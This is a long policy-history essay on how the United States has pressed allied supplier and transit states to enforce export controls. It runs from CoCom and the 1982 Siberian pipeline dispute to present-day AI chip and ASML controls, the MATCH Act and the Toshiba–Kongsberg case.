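# Pressuring transit and supplier states to enforce export controls: CoCom, the Khan network, the Proliferation Security Initiative and AI chips

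## Why export controls depend on third countries

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how leave the country. States use export controls to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals. Arms are the simple case, and most of the difficulty comes from dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools that can cut tractor parts or submarine propellers. In 1949 the United States set up a comprehensive peacetime system of export controls, aimed chiefly at the Soviet Union and its allies, and it now uses successors to those rules to keep advanced computing chips from China. In both periods the target state, meaning the country being denied the goods, could turn to third countries, some of which make similar goods while others buy American goods and resell them.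 A control that the United States imposes alone therefore works only as far as other countries' laws, firms and customs officers allow.

### Licences and end-user statements

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular kind of export. Most trade doesn't need one, but according to the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses*, even an ordinary commercial product may, depending on the destination, the end user or the end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use items. BIS reported in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 that it processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and took 62 days on average.

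A licensing officer has to decide before the goods leave, relying on what the foreign buyer promises in an end-user statement. In the wording that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prescribes, the buyer and the recipient declare whether they will use the goods as equipment in their own factory, build them into a product for named markets, resell them inside a named country, or re-export them to another country. They certify that the facts are true and undertake to report any material change. They also promise not to send the goods to any country that the licence does not cover, or to pass them to anyone if they have reason to believe that the goods will end up somewhere contrary to the statement. A false statement can bring a fine, prison, and the loss of access to American exports.

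Those penalties hurt a firm that has assets in the United States or wants to keep buying there, but they matter much less to a shell company registered last month for one deal. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after the goods had shipped. That is roughly one check for every 17 licence applications. Officers based at US embassies make most of the checks, and the host governments can make their job easy or impossible.

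### How a control fails

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) warns that if the United States alone restricts an item that foreign sources can supply, the control may fail to deny it and may hurt American firms as well. In July 1978, for example, President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed himself the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French firm, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1979). Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, compared unilateral controls to "damming half the river", according to *The Cold War History of Export Controls* by Galeev and Sastry.

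A licensing officer may approve a sale to an acceptable buyer, who then sends the goods to a user or country that the licence did not allow. This is called diversion. The method is old, but the alleged scale of one recent case is unusual. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia.

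The Tass computer came from a supplier state, a third country whose firms make the controlled item or a part of it. To stop such a sale, Washington has to persuade another government or company to turn down money. Transit states, like those in Southeast Asia in the Super Micro indictment, are countries that controlled goods pass through or where traders resell and relabel them. A transit state need not give up any industry, but it has to commit customs officers, investigators and court time to goods it neither made nor wanted, because of a rivalry between other countries. AI has added the host state, whose data centres hold chips that customers in the target state can use over the internet. Galeev and Sastry list data centres in countries like Malaysia, and remote access through cloud services, among the ways around current US controls. The chips can stay at their licensed location, so a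 customs search finds nothing wrong. One country may play several of these roles. Malaysia is now a host state, and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan also manufactured parts there.

The United States can also choose whether to put pressure on a firm, a government or a shipment. It can punish a firm by fining it, cutting it off from American goods or closing the American market to it, as Congress did in the 1980s after subsidiaries of Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold milling machines to the Soviet Union. It can bargain with a government over aid, arms or trade terms; BIS reports that recent US trade agreements with several countries require them to align with American controls. Or it can try to stop a shipment on its way. A government can reach every company on its territory, but it needs a law, trained officials and a reason to enforce it. Punishing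 a firm is quicker, but its competitors can still take the order. Seizing a cargo doesn't require persuading anyone, only good intelligence about which box is on which ship and the legal right to open it, but the next cargo may take another route.

### CoCom

The longest attempt to organise supplier states was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States, Britain and France secretly worked out its framework with other West European governments by November 1949. It began operating on 1 January 1950 with those three countries as members, along with Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. When CoCom ended, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

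CoCom had no treaty behind it. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed and described a gentlemen's agreement to follow licensing rules that the members set unanimously. At first, American aid held the members together. In 1949 the aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 explicitly threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. The United States never carried out the threat, but this is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because the Act let the president waive a cut-off and American officials agreed to exceptions in CoCom partly to give him grounds for a waiver. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the American aid.

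CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list for dual-use items, and nearly all the disputes were about the industrial list. Members embargoed the most sensitive items on it, sold others only up to agreed quantities, and sold a third group freely if they monitored the end use and reported the sale. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958 as European governments pushed for more trade. It stood at 149 in 1976.

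A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government to seek an exception. CoCom delegates met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and every member had to agree. The Congressional Research Service, in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, notes that this gave each member a veto over the others' exports, and that the United States was the most likely to use it. In 1977 CoCom rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Yet 419 of the requests were American, mostly because American companies led the world in computers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the members stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, though not for Eastern Europe. By the mid-1980s they had also graded the dual-use list, so that only the most advanced items needed unanimous approval and a government could approve the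 least advanced on its own.

CoCom left enforcement to its members. It could not punish anyone, and a company that broke the rules faced only its national courts. A government could overrule a refusal by declaring a national interest, which happened about 12 times in the first 30 years. This low count is poor evidence of discipline, because awkward cases often never came before the committee. Britain, for example, took its plan to sell Harrier jets to China directly to its allies at the highest political level. American officials mostly opposed giving the arrangement a firmer legal basis. West German officials thought that it would collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because France and others would not acknowledge it in public.

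CoCom members used paperwork between governments to prevent diversion. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (National Academies, 1987) explains that, under the import certificate and delivery verification system, the importing country's government took responsibility for preventing re-export to the Soviet bloc. Coverage was patchy outside CoCom. The US Commerce Department required import certificates from India and Hong Kong, accepted a signed end-use statement from buyers in some other countries, and asked for no assurance from some in Central and South America. Neutral Austria cooperated as a transit state by honouring the re-export conditions attached to foreign goods, but as a supplier it restricted its own products only to prevent shortages or price swings.

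After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to disband it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 founding members in July 1996 by its own account, including Russia, and now has 42. Members share a control list and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and the arrangement names no target state. China is not a member. Because members have no common duty to refuse sales to China, the United States has to negotiate country by country to deny it technology.

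### Centrifuges and AI chips

Nuclear technology has its own rules. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. India's nuclear test in 1974 showed that a buyer could use nuclear goods acquired for peaceful purposes to make a bomb. The main exporters, including France, which was then outside the treaty, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (Arms Control Association, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*). The group has 48 participating governments (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*), and its guidelines cover nuclear equipment and dual-use items. Much nuclear smuggling has involved gas centrifuges. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a far higher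 share. A centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall and the gas near the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. A typical rotor is one to two metres high and turns 50,000 to 70,000 times a minute, with its wall moving at 400 to 500 metres a second (French physics institute IN2P3, *A separation process economical in energy, but proliferating*). One machine changes the mixture only marginally, so the gas must pass through thousands. Each needs a precisely balanced rotor, low-friction bearings and surfaces that resist a highly corrosive gas. A country that cannot make these parts has to buy them by the thousand, usually in several places, and every order gives a supplier or customs officer a chance to notice.

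An AI chip is a processor with many arithmetic units working in parallel, which suits it to the vast number of multiplications needed to train and run AI models. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of linked chips or more for weeks or months, and need further chips to serve users, so smuggling in a few processors would not be enough to build a competitive laboratory. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. The purpose, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in *Export Controls* (2025), is to limit access to semiconductors that could help China build military systems powered by AI. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the administration replaced a presumption of denial for some advanced chips with case-by-case review, provided that exporters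 meet conditions including security and testing requirements. Third countries are involved from the start, because the leading American-designed chips are made in Taiwan, in factories that depend on machines from the Netherlands and Japan.

### Judging whether pressure worked

Scholars disagree about whether CoCom succeeded, largely because they measure different things. Galeev and Sastry think that for practical purposes it did. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares CoCom with the present controls on China, counts it a clear failure if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military peer, but finds the result less clear if the aim was to preserve a technological lead. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated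 that the lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, as the Soviets acquired Western technology. But Soviet industry was also bad at absorbing the technology it got, so the size of the lead is weak evidence of how well the allies policed their exports.

Narrower questions are more useful for assessing pressure on third countries: whether the third country changed its behaviour, whether the flow of controlled items to the target state fell, and what drawbacks the pressure had.

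Changed behaviour has to mean cancelled contracts, refused licences or prosecutions, since a state can easily sign an agreement without acting on it. Even these changes may not reduce the flow of controlled goods if buyers move to another port. The flow is the hardest thing to observe, because smugglers hide it and official statistics mostly record enforcement. BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, against about $16 million in 2024. This is good evidence of tougher enforcement, but smuggling could have gone up or down over the same period.

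Export controls cause lost sales and delays. A presidential task force found in the late 1970s that CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. Controls also cause resentment. French officials complained that Washington could hold up French re-exports of American technology while American multinationals supplied the same Eastern customers from their European subsidiaries. A government that believes this charge, fair or not, has less reason to help the next time, and its companies have a reason to look for non-American parts.

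## Applying national law to goods and firms abroad

CoCom could restrict only what all its members agreed to restrict. When the United States wanted to restrict more, it could apply its own export law to goods and firms in other countries. A national rule that applies outside the country that made it is called an extraterritorial control.

### How the law reaches abroad

American officials can claim authority over a sale by a Belgian firm to a Hungarian one only if it has some link to the United States. The oldest such link is the origin of the goods. A machine tool from Ohio stays under American jurisdiction after it leaves the country, so its Belgian owner needs an American re-export licence to send it to Hungary, as well as any licence Belgium requires. Each later buyer has the same duty, even one who has never dealt with an American.

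American parts inside a foreign product can also bring it under American export rules. This usually happens if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of the product's value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. For example, a $1 million machine that a German company assembles for a Chinese customer comes under the rules if it contains $300,000 of controlled American parts, but normally doesn't if it contains $200,000. A firm can avoid the rules by buying a few parts elsewhere, so regulators have set the threshold at zero for some items.

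The foreign direct product rule goes further by requiring a licence for certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or tools, even when the goods contain nothing American. The rule dates from 1959, but for most of its history few people outside the trade had heard of it.

Claims to jurisdiction based on ownership have caused the most bitter arguments. In 1965 the US Treasury told the American parent of Fruehauf-France to stop its subsidiary from supplying truck trailers for China. The French directors went to court, which appointed an administrator to carry out the contract, and the Treasury dropped the matter. Nationality can also be a basis for jurisdiction. Since October 2022 American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even where no American goods are involved, as explained in *Understanding U.S.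 Allies' Current Legal Authority* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

These rules do not entitle American officials to search a factory in Eindhoven or arrest its managers, so officials rely on what the firm wants from the United States. In April 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in breach of the foreign direct product rule. A denial order is a stronger penalty than a fine. It forbids anyone, anywhere, to supply the named firm with goods subject to American rules, and a Japanese distributor who ignores it risks receiving one too. The damage depends on how long the named firm can work without American parts, software and data. The firm's own government may also order it to disregard the American rule, in which case its managers cannot obey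 both countries' laws.

### The Battle Act

The United States first threatened uncooperative allies with the loss of aid, rather than penalties on their firms. The Battle Act cut off aid to any country that knowingly let arms or atomic materials go to the Soviet bloc, and the president could not waive this. For other strategic goods, he could continue aid if he found that cutting it off would clearly harm American security.

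Presidents relied on that exception and never cut off aid. In July 1952, for instance, President Truman continued aid to Denmark after a Danish shipyard delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union under an older commitment. Punishing a founding member of NATO over one ship would have weakened the alliance that the embargo was meant to protect, and the same problem arose with every important ally.

Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, says the first CoCom lists leaned toward American preferences because the allies depended financially on the United States. But Europe recovered, and the Korean armistice of 1953 removed the most pressing reason for a wide embargo. In February 1954 Prime Minister Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that controls on civilian trade should be substantially relaxed, and CoCom shortened its lists that August. In May 1957 Britain announced, without American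 consent, that it would stop applying tighter limits to China than to the Soviet Union. Other members followed, and CoCom cut the lists again in 1958.

The unanimity rule let the United States block individual sales, but it was much less useful for defending an unpopular control list. British and French customs officers enforced the controls, and a government that thought an item harmless had little reason to make them search carefully for it. President Eisenhower also doubted the value of a broad embargo. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Washington put alliance solidarity first in the later 1950s and the 1960s and generally deferred to its partners' wish for narrow controls.

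The United States kept a longer list than CoCom's and required re-export licences even for items that CoCom let its members sell. This mismatch was a nuisance for two decades and became a crisis in 1982.

### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s West European firms and banks were helping the Soviet Union build a gas pipeline from Urengoy, in western Siberia, to the Czechoslovak border, a distance of about 4,500 kilometres. From there the gas would go to West Germany, France and other buyers. Gas loses pressure as it travels, so the line needed about 40 compressor stations driven by turbines. AEG-Kanis in West Germany, Nuovo Pignone in Italy and John Brown Engineering in Scotland had orders for 125 turbines of a General Electric design. They built the turbines under licence but bought the rotors, the spinning core of the machine, from General Electric.

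The Reagan administration thought the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe would earn Moscow hard currency and give it a hold over Europe's energy supply. The Europeans expected it to bring jobs and an alternative to Middle Eastern oil. CoCom permitted the export of the equipment, so Washington could not use CoCom to block it. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan suspended licences for American oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union. By then, General Electric had delivered just over 20 sets of rotors. One European company, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, held a licence to make more.

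At the Versailles summit in June 1982, Reagan failed to get firm allied limits on credit to Moscow. Less than two weeks later, on 18 June, he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made oil and gas equipment under American licences. The ban now stopped Alsthom's rotors as well as General Electric's, and it applied to contracts that the Europeans had already signed.

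Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest friend among the allied leaders, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that the French foreign minister spoke of economic warfare against allies. In August the European Community told Washington in a formal note that the measures violated international law. European officials pointed out that Reagan had ended the embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before, and that American farmers were still selling.

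Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament had passed mainly with American antitrust suits in mind, let the trade secretary forbid British companies to obey foreign measures that damaged British trade. On 2 August the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used it to order four companies, including John Brown, to ignore the American ban. John Brown's contract was worth £104 million, and unemployment on Clydeside was high. France had announced in July that its companies must honour their contracts. When Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, hesitated, the French government requisitioned its services. On 26 August a Soviet freighter left Le Havre with the first three of the 21 compressors that the company had contracted to build.

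Washington issued denial orders the same day against Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, a French contractor on the pipeline. It did the same to Nuovo Pignone and John Brown in September and AEG-Kanis in October. The first orders cut the firms off from all American goods and technology, but the Commerce Department soon narrowed them to oil and gas equipment. Dresser France was especially vulnerable because it worked from its parent's designs, and Dresser Industries cut off its access to the technical data on the group's American computers. John Brown already had some of its General Electric rotors, so it could ship the turbines that contained them.

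A Dutch court sided with the Europeans without an order from its government. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, had refused to deliver seismic instruments to a French customer who meant to send them to the Soviet Union. On 17 September the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them. The judge held that American ownership did not give the United States jurisdiction over a Dutch company's contract.

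Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. He said the allies had agreed to strengthen CoCom, to coordinate their lending and to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives. The French government replied the same day that it was not a party to any such agreement.

### Who gained from the dispute

Reagan presented the outcome as a trade of the sanctions for a common policy. His defenders can point out that Western governments agreed in 1983 to avoid undue dependence on a single gas supplier, that a second pipeline the Soviets had discussed did not go ahead, and that CoCom revised its controls on computers in 1984. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, however, concludes that the European governments defied Washington and that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

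The second reading is much stronger on the equipment itself, because the firms shipped it and Siberian gas reached France in January 1984. The argument for Reagan has to rest on later cooperation, which also had other causes. Recession had reduced Europe's demand for gas. French intelligence had also obtained documents from a KGB officer showing how much Western technology the Soviets were stealing, which would have worried the allies even without a dispute over turbines. The dispute did bring export controls to the attention of heads of government, which may have hastened the tightening of those controls.

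American companies also lost business. Caterpillar, which had supplied pipelaying tractors to the Soviet Union, lost orders to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to impose foreign policy export controls that broke existing contracts, but it did not end the practice of applying such controls abroad.

### The foreign direct product rule and chips

Avoiding American technology is harder for a chipmaker today than it was for a foreign turbine maker in 1982, which could hope to find a design or a supplier without American ties. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security as saying that virtually no chip in the world can be produced without some American tools or design software. Even if a factory in Taiwan makes a Chinese company's chip with no American parts, it will have used American machines, which is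 enough for the foreign direct product rule to apply.

The United States showed how strong this link was in 2020, when it widened the rule to cut off Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best processors, stopped accepting its orders in May and ended shipments by mid-September, even though Huawei had been one of its largest customers. The Taiwanese government did not need to ban the sales, and it did not order TSMC to continue them. In October 2022 Washington applied the same method to advanced computing chips for China as a whole.

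Chip-making tools were harder to control. A Chinese factory with the right machines can make its own chips without anyone's permission, and two of the main suppliers of those machines are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML specialises in lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which no other company makes, produce the most advanced chips. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can produce somewhat less advanced chips, or nearly as advanced ones with more steps and more waste. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let the company's licence to do so lapse.

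### Dutch and Japanese controls

The American rules of October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese factories but left their Dutch and Japanese rivals free to take over much of the business, as Bown warned at the time. In early 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan and the Netherlands then adopted controls that did not name China. Japan required export licenses for 23 types of chip-making equipment under its 1949 foreign trade law. The Netherlands issued a regulation in June 2023 under an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

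Accounts of how Washington got this result differ. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls it a political success and credits persistent diplomacy, detailed technical talks and the goodwill from joint action against Russia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a former Biden official as saying that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", and that there were "hammers in the background", meaning extraterritorial controls. Both accounts are plausible. Negotiators could be patient and polite because everyone involved knew about the foreign direct product rule. According to Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, some politicians and executives in Tokyo feared provoking Beijing and losing Chinese customers, but Japan went ahead anyway.

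The two governments changed their behaviour, but the effect on the flow of machines was smaller, partly because the countries acted at different times. Chinese firms used the months between the American announcement and the allied ones to stockpile DUV machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has since used such machines to make 7-nanometre-class and 5-nanometre-class chips, though it gets fewer usable chips per wafer than TSMC.

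In October 2023 the United States set the threshold of American content for certain advanced lithography machines at zero, which gave it authority over some DUV machines that Dutch rules did not cover. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for two of these, the 1970i and 1980i. The South China Morning Post reported that this aligned Dutch rules with American ones, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of coercion. In April 2025 the Netherlands introduced similar requirements for some measuring and inspection equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* notes that the Dutch company ASML would now apply for licences to its own government instead of the American one. The Dutch government thus regained control over ASML's exports by adopting restrictions close to those Washington had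 already chosen.

The American rules of 2 December 2024 turned this into a general bargain. They extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chip tools that contain any American-origin chip. Since chips made with American machines count as American, CSIS concludes that effectively every chip qualifies, so the rule covers almost every modern tool. But the United States exempted more than 30 countries that had equivalent controls or that it expected to adopt them, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. An exempt government continues to license its own exporters as long as Washington is satisfied with how it uses that power, whereas Reagan offered the Europeans nothing similar in June 1982.

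CSIS finds that none of the allies has a meaningful counterpart to the foreign direct product rule, and that none has publicly blacklisted Chinese AI and chip firms as the United States has. According to Kilcrease, the Netherlands and Japan also never barred their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

The longest argument has been about maintenance. Lithography machines need spare parts, adjustment and software updates, so a ban on servicing would gradually slow even the factories that bought their machines legally. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration prepared to send a delegation to the Netherlands to press for tighter controls, including on servicing. The administration later told allies that it was considering the most severe trade restrictions available if ASML and Tokyo Electron went on supplying China. The second Trump administration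 made the same demand. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, complained to Congress that allies were "backfilling", or selling what American firms could not, and threatened to act alone (van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). American toolmakers have a real grievance, because the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories where American companies may not (ChinaTalk, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*).

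### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to settle the matter by statute. Its Senate sponsors want to stop the United States and its partners from selling China machines that it cannot build itself, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

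The bill would give American agencies 60 days to identify the equipment and Chinese factories that it covers, Tom's Hardware reports. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with supplier states, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. If an ally did not match the American restrictions in time, the department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Past administrations could delay this step for as long as talks seemed useful. The controls would cover more DUV machines and the servicing of machines already in China.

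The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In late November the bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill in December, but it had not become law by 5 December.

Estimates of what ASML could lose vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025, and Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026. Fast-growing demand from elsewhere lifted ASML's sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter. The company could probably withstand the loss of Chinese sales better now than when the dispute began.

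### The allies' objections

The Dutch government objects above all to the bill's extraterritorial aspects. In May 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that he had complained about them to Congress and the administration, the South China Morning Post reported. On 23 June he met Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and members of Congress in Washington (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). He called his appeal to Congress "exceptional" (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). The Netherlands was evidently willing to cooperate with the United States on chips, provided that it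 made its own licensing decisions.

Dutch and EU officials objected more strongly in the autumn. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Four days later Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on one another, and on 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) collected these remarks. The outlet is Chinese state media and has reason to play up the quarrel, but Dutch reporting confirms that the quarrel is real. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Jetten has since announced a direct appeal to Congress.

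Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, raises a practical objection, arguing that limits on sales would push Chinese competitors to develop their own machines faster. The Dutch parliament also warned American lawmakers that they might undermine the technological lead they wanted to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). Dassen's argument suits ASML's interests, and it is weaker than it looks because China is already spending heavily on its own lithography and would be unlikely to stop if ASML kept selling. It is stronger for older machines, which Chinese firms are closer to copying, than for EUV. Park argues instead that the controls impose uneven costs on allied economies, and that Washington should acknowledge and offset those costs if it wants cooperation to last.

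### Leverage in 1982 and now

The United States has much more leverage over ASML than it had over John Brown in 1982, because ASML still needs American parts. John Brown could defy Washington because some of its rotors had already arrived and Alsthom knew how to make more. ASML builds important parts of its EUV light sources in San Diego and buys other American components. The Dutch government could forbid ASML to obey the MATCH Act, as Britain forbade John Brown to obey Reagan, but it could not supply those parts if the United States withheld them.

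A full denial order against ASML is nevertheless hard to imagine. ASML is the only source of the machines used to make processors for American AI developers, and American chipmakers also depend on it. Cutting it off would harm the American chip industry in roughly the way Washington hopes to harm China's. The Battle Act had the same weakness, since ending aid would have damaged the alliance it was supposed to serve. Smaller penalties or withholding particular parts from machines bound for China would be more believable.

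The target state has also changed. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. China can retaliate by withholding critical minerals, as it has against the United States. In 1982 Soviet armies were stationed across the border from West Germany. The Netherlands faces no comparable threat from China, so a Dutch minister has a harder time explaining to voters why ASML should give up sales there.

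Bown observes that allied leaders may escape some Chinese retaliation by blaming American pressure for their controls, but he doubts that democracies can sustain a policy for long on those terms. The excuse also became less useful in April 2026, when China's State Council issued regulations that provide for countermeasures against what it considers unlawful foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction.

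Foreign manufacturers can also respond by removing American content. After the United States tightened controls on satellites, American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, a decline that *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes to the restrictions. Removing American content from chips would take much longer, because the tools and software behind every modern chip are harder to replace than a satellite component, but each extension of the rule gives companies another reason to start.

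## Closing the home market to offending firms: the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

In the pipeline dispute, Washington could claim authority over European turbines because they contained American rotors or followed American designs. It had no such claim over the milling machines that the Toshiba Machine Company of Japan sold to a Soviet shipyard in the early 1980s. The machines were Japanese and their controllers were Norwegian, so neither seller needed an American licence. But Toshiba Machine's parent company sold billions of dollars' worth of electronics a year in the United States, and Congress threatened to stop those sales.

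### The contracts

In early 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, for machines that could cut very large ship propellers. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, which exported through its regular broker, C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) reports that Toshiba Machine later admitted it had used its regular broker to avoid making licensing officials suspicious. Kongsberg Trading, a subsidiary of the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, agreed to provide the computers that would guide the cutters and software for designing propellers.

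The parties signed five contracts in 1981. C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four milling machines, with spare parts and service for five years. Kongsberg sold Tekmashimport the controllers and agreed with Toshiba Machine to send them to Japan, where Toshiba Machine would fit them to the machines before shipment. In the last two contracts, each manufacturer agreed to pay Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

The four machines cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across. They had nine axes, or separate movements that the computer could control at once. CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis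 model to an electric power company in Leningrad. The model did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, but MITI approved the licence, and nobody noticed that the company had shipped something else. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for similarly simple equipment.

The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where two were in place by December 1983. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips over 18 months to install them, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Toshiba Machine also disguised four five-axis propeller milling machines as drilling machines and sold them to the Soviets for $10.7 million. All four were working in Leningrad by late 1984.

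### Why more axes make a quieter propeller

A propeller blade is twisted because its tip moves through the water much faster than its root. A three-axis milling machine can bring its spinning tool to most points on a blade, but the tool always points in the same direction, so it leaves ridges on the steeper parts and cannot reach behind neighbouring blades. Workers have to grind the ridges away by hand, so no two blades are quite the same. A five-axis machine can also tilt the tool or the propeller, which keeps the tool at the right angle as it follows the surface.

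The accuracy matters because of two kinds of noise. A blade moving through water lowers the pressure on one of its faces. If the pressure falls far enough, bubbles of vapour form and collapse noisily, which is called cavitation. Ridges and errors in the curve create extra spots of low pressure, so a badly made propeller starts to cavitate at a lower speed.

The other noise is a hum, made as each blade passes through the disturbed water behind the submarine's fins. A seven-bladed propeller turning twice a second hums at 14 cycles per second, and sounds this low travel a long way. Designers can weaken the hum by sweeping the blades back in a curve, so that each enters the disturbed water gradually, but such blades are harder to cut. Ira Dyer, a professor of ocean engineering, said that listeners off Virginia could hear one watt of sound from a submarine's propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar.

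### Discovery and denial

Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that in December 1985 the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money to keep quiet, received none and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had made the discovery from a series of clues. Both accounts could be true, since the letter may have been one of the clues.

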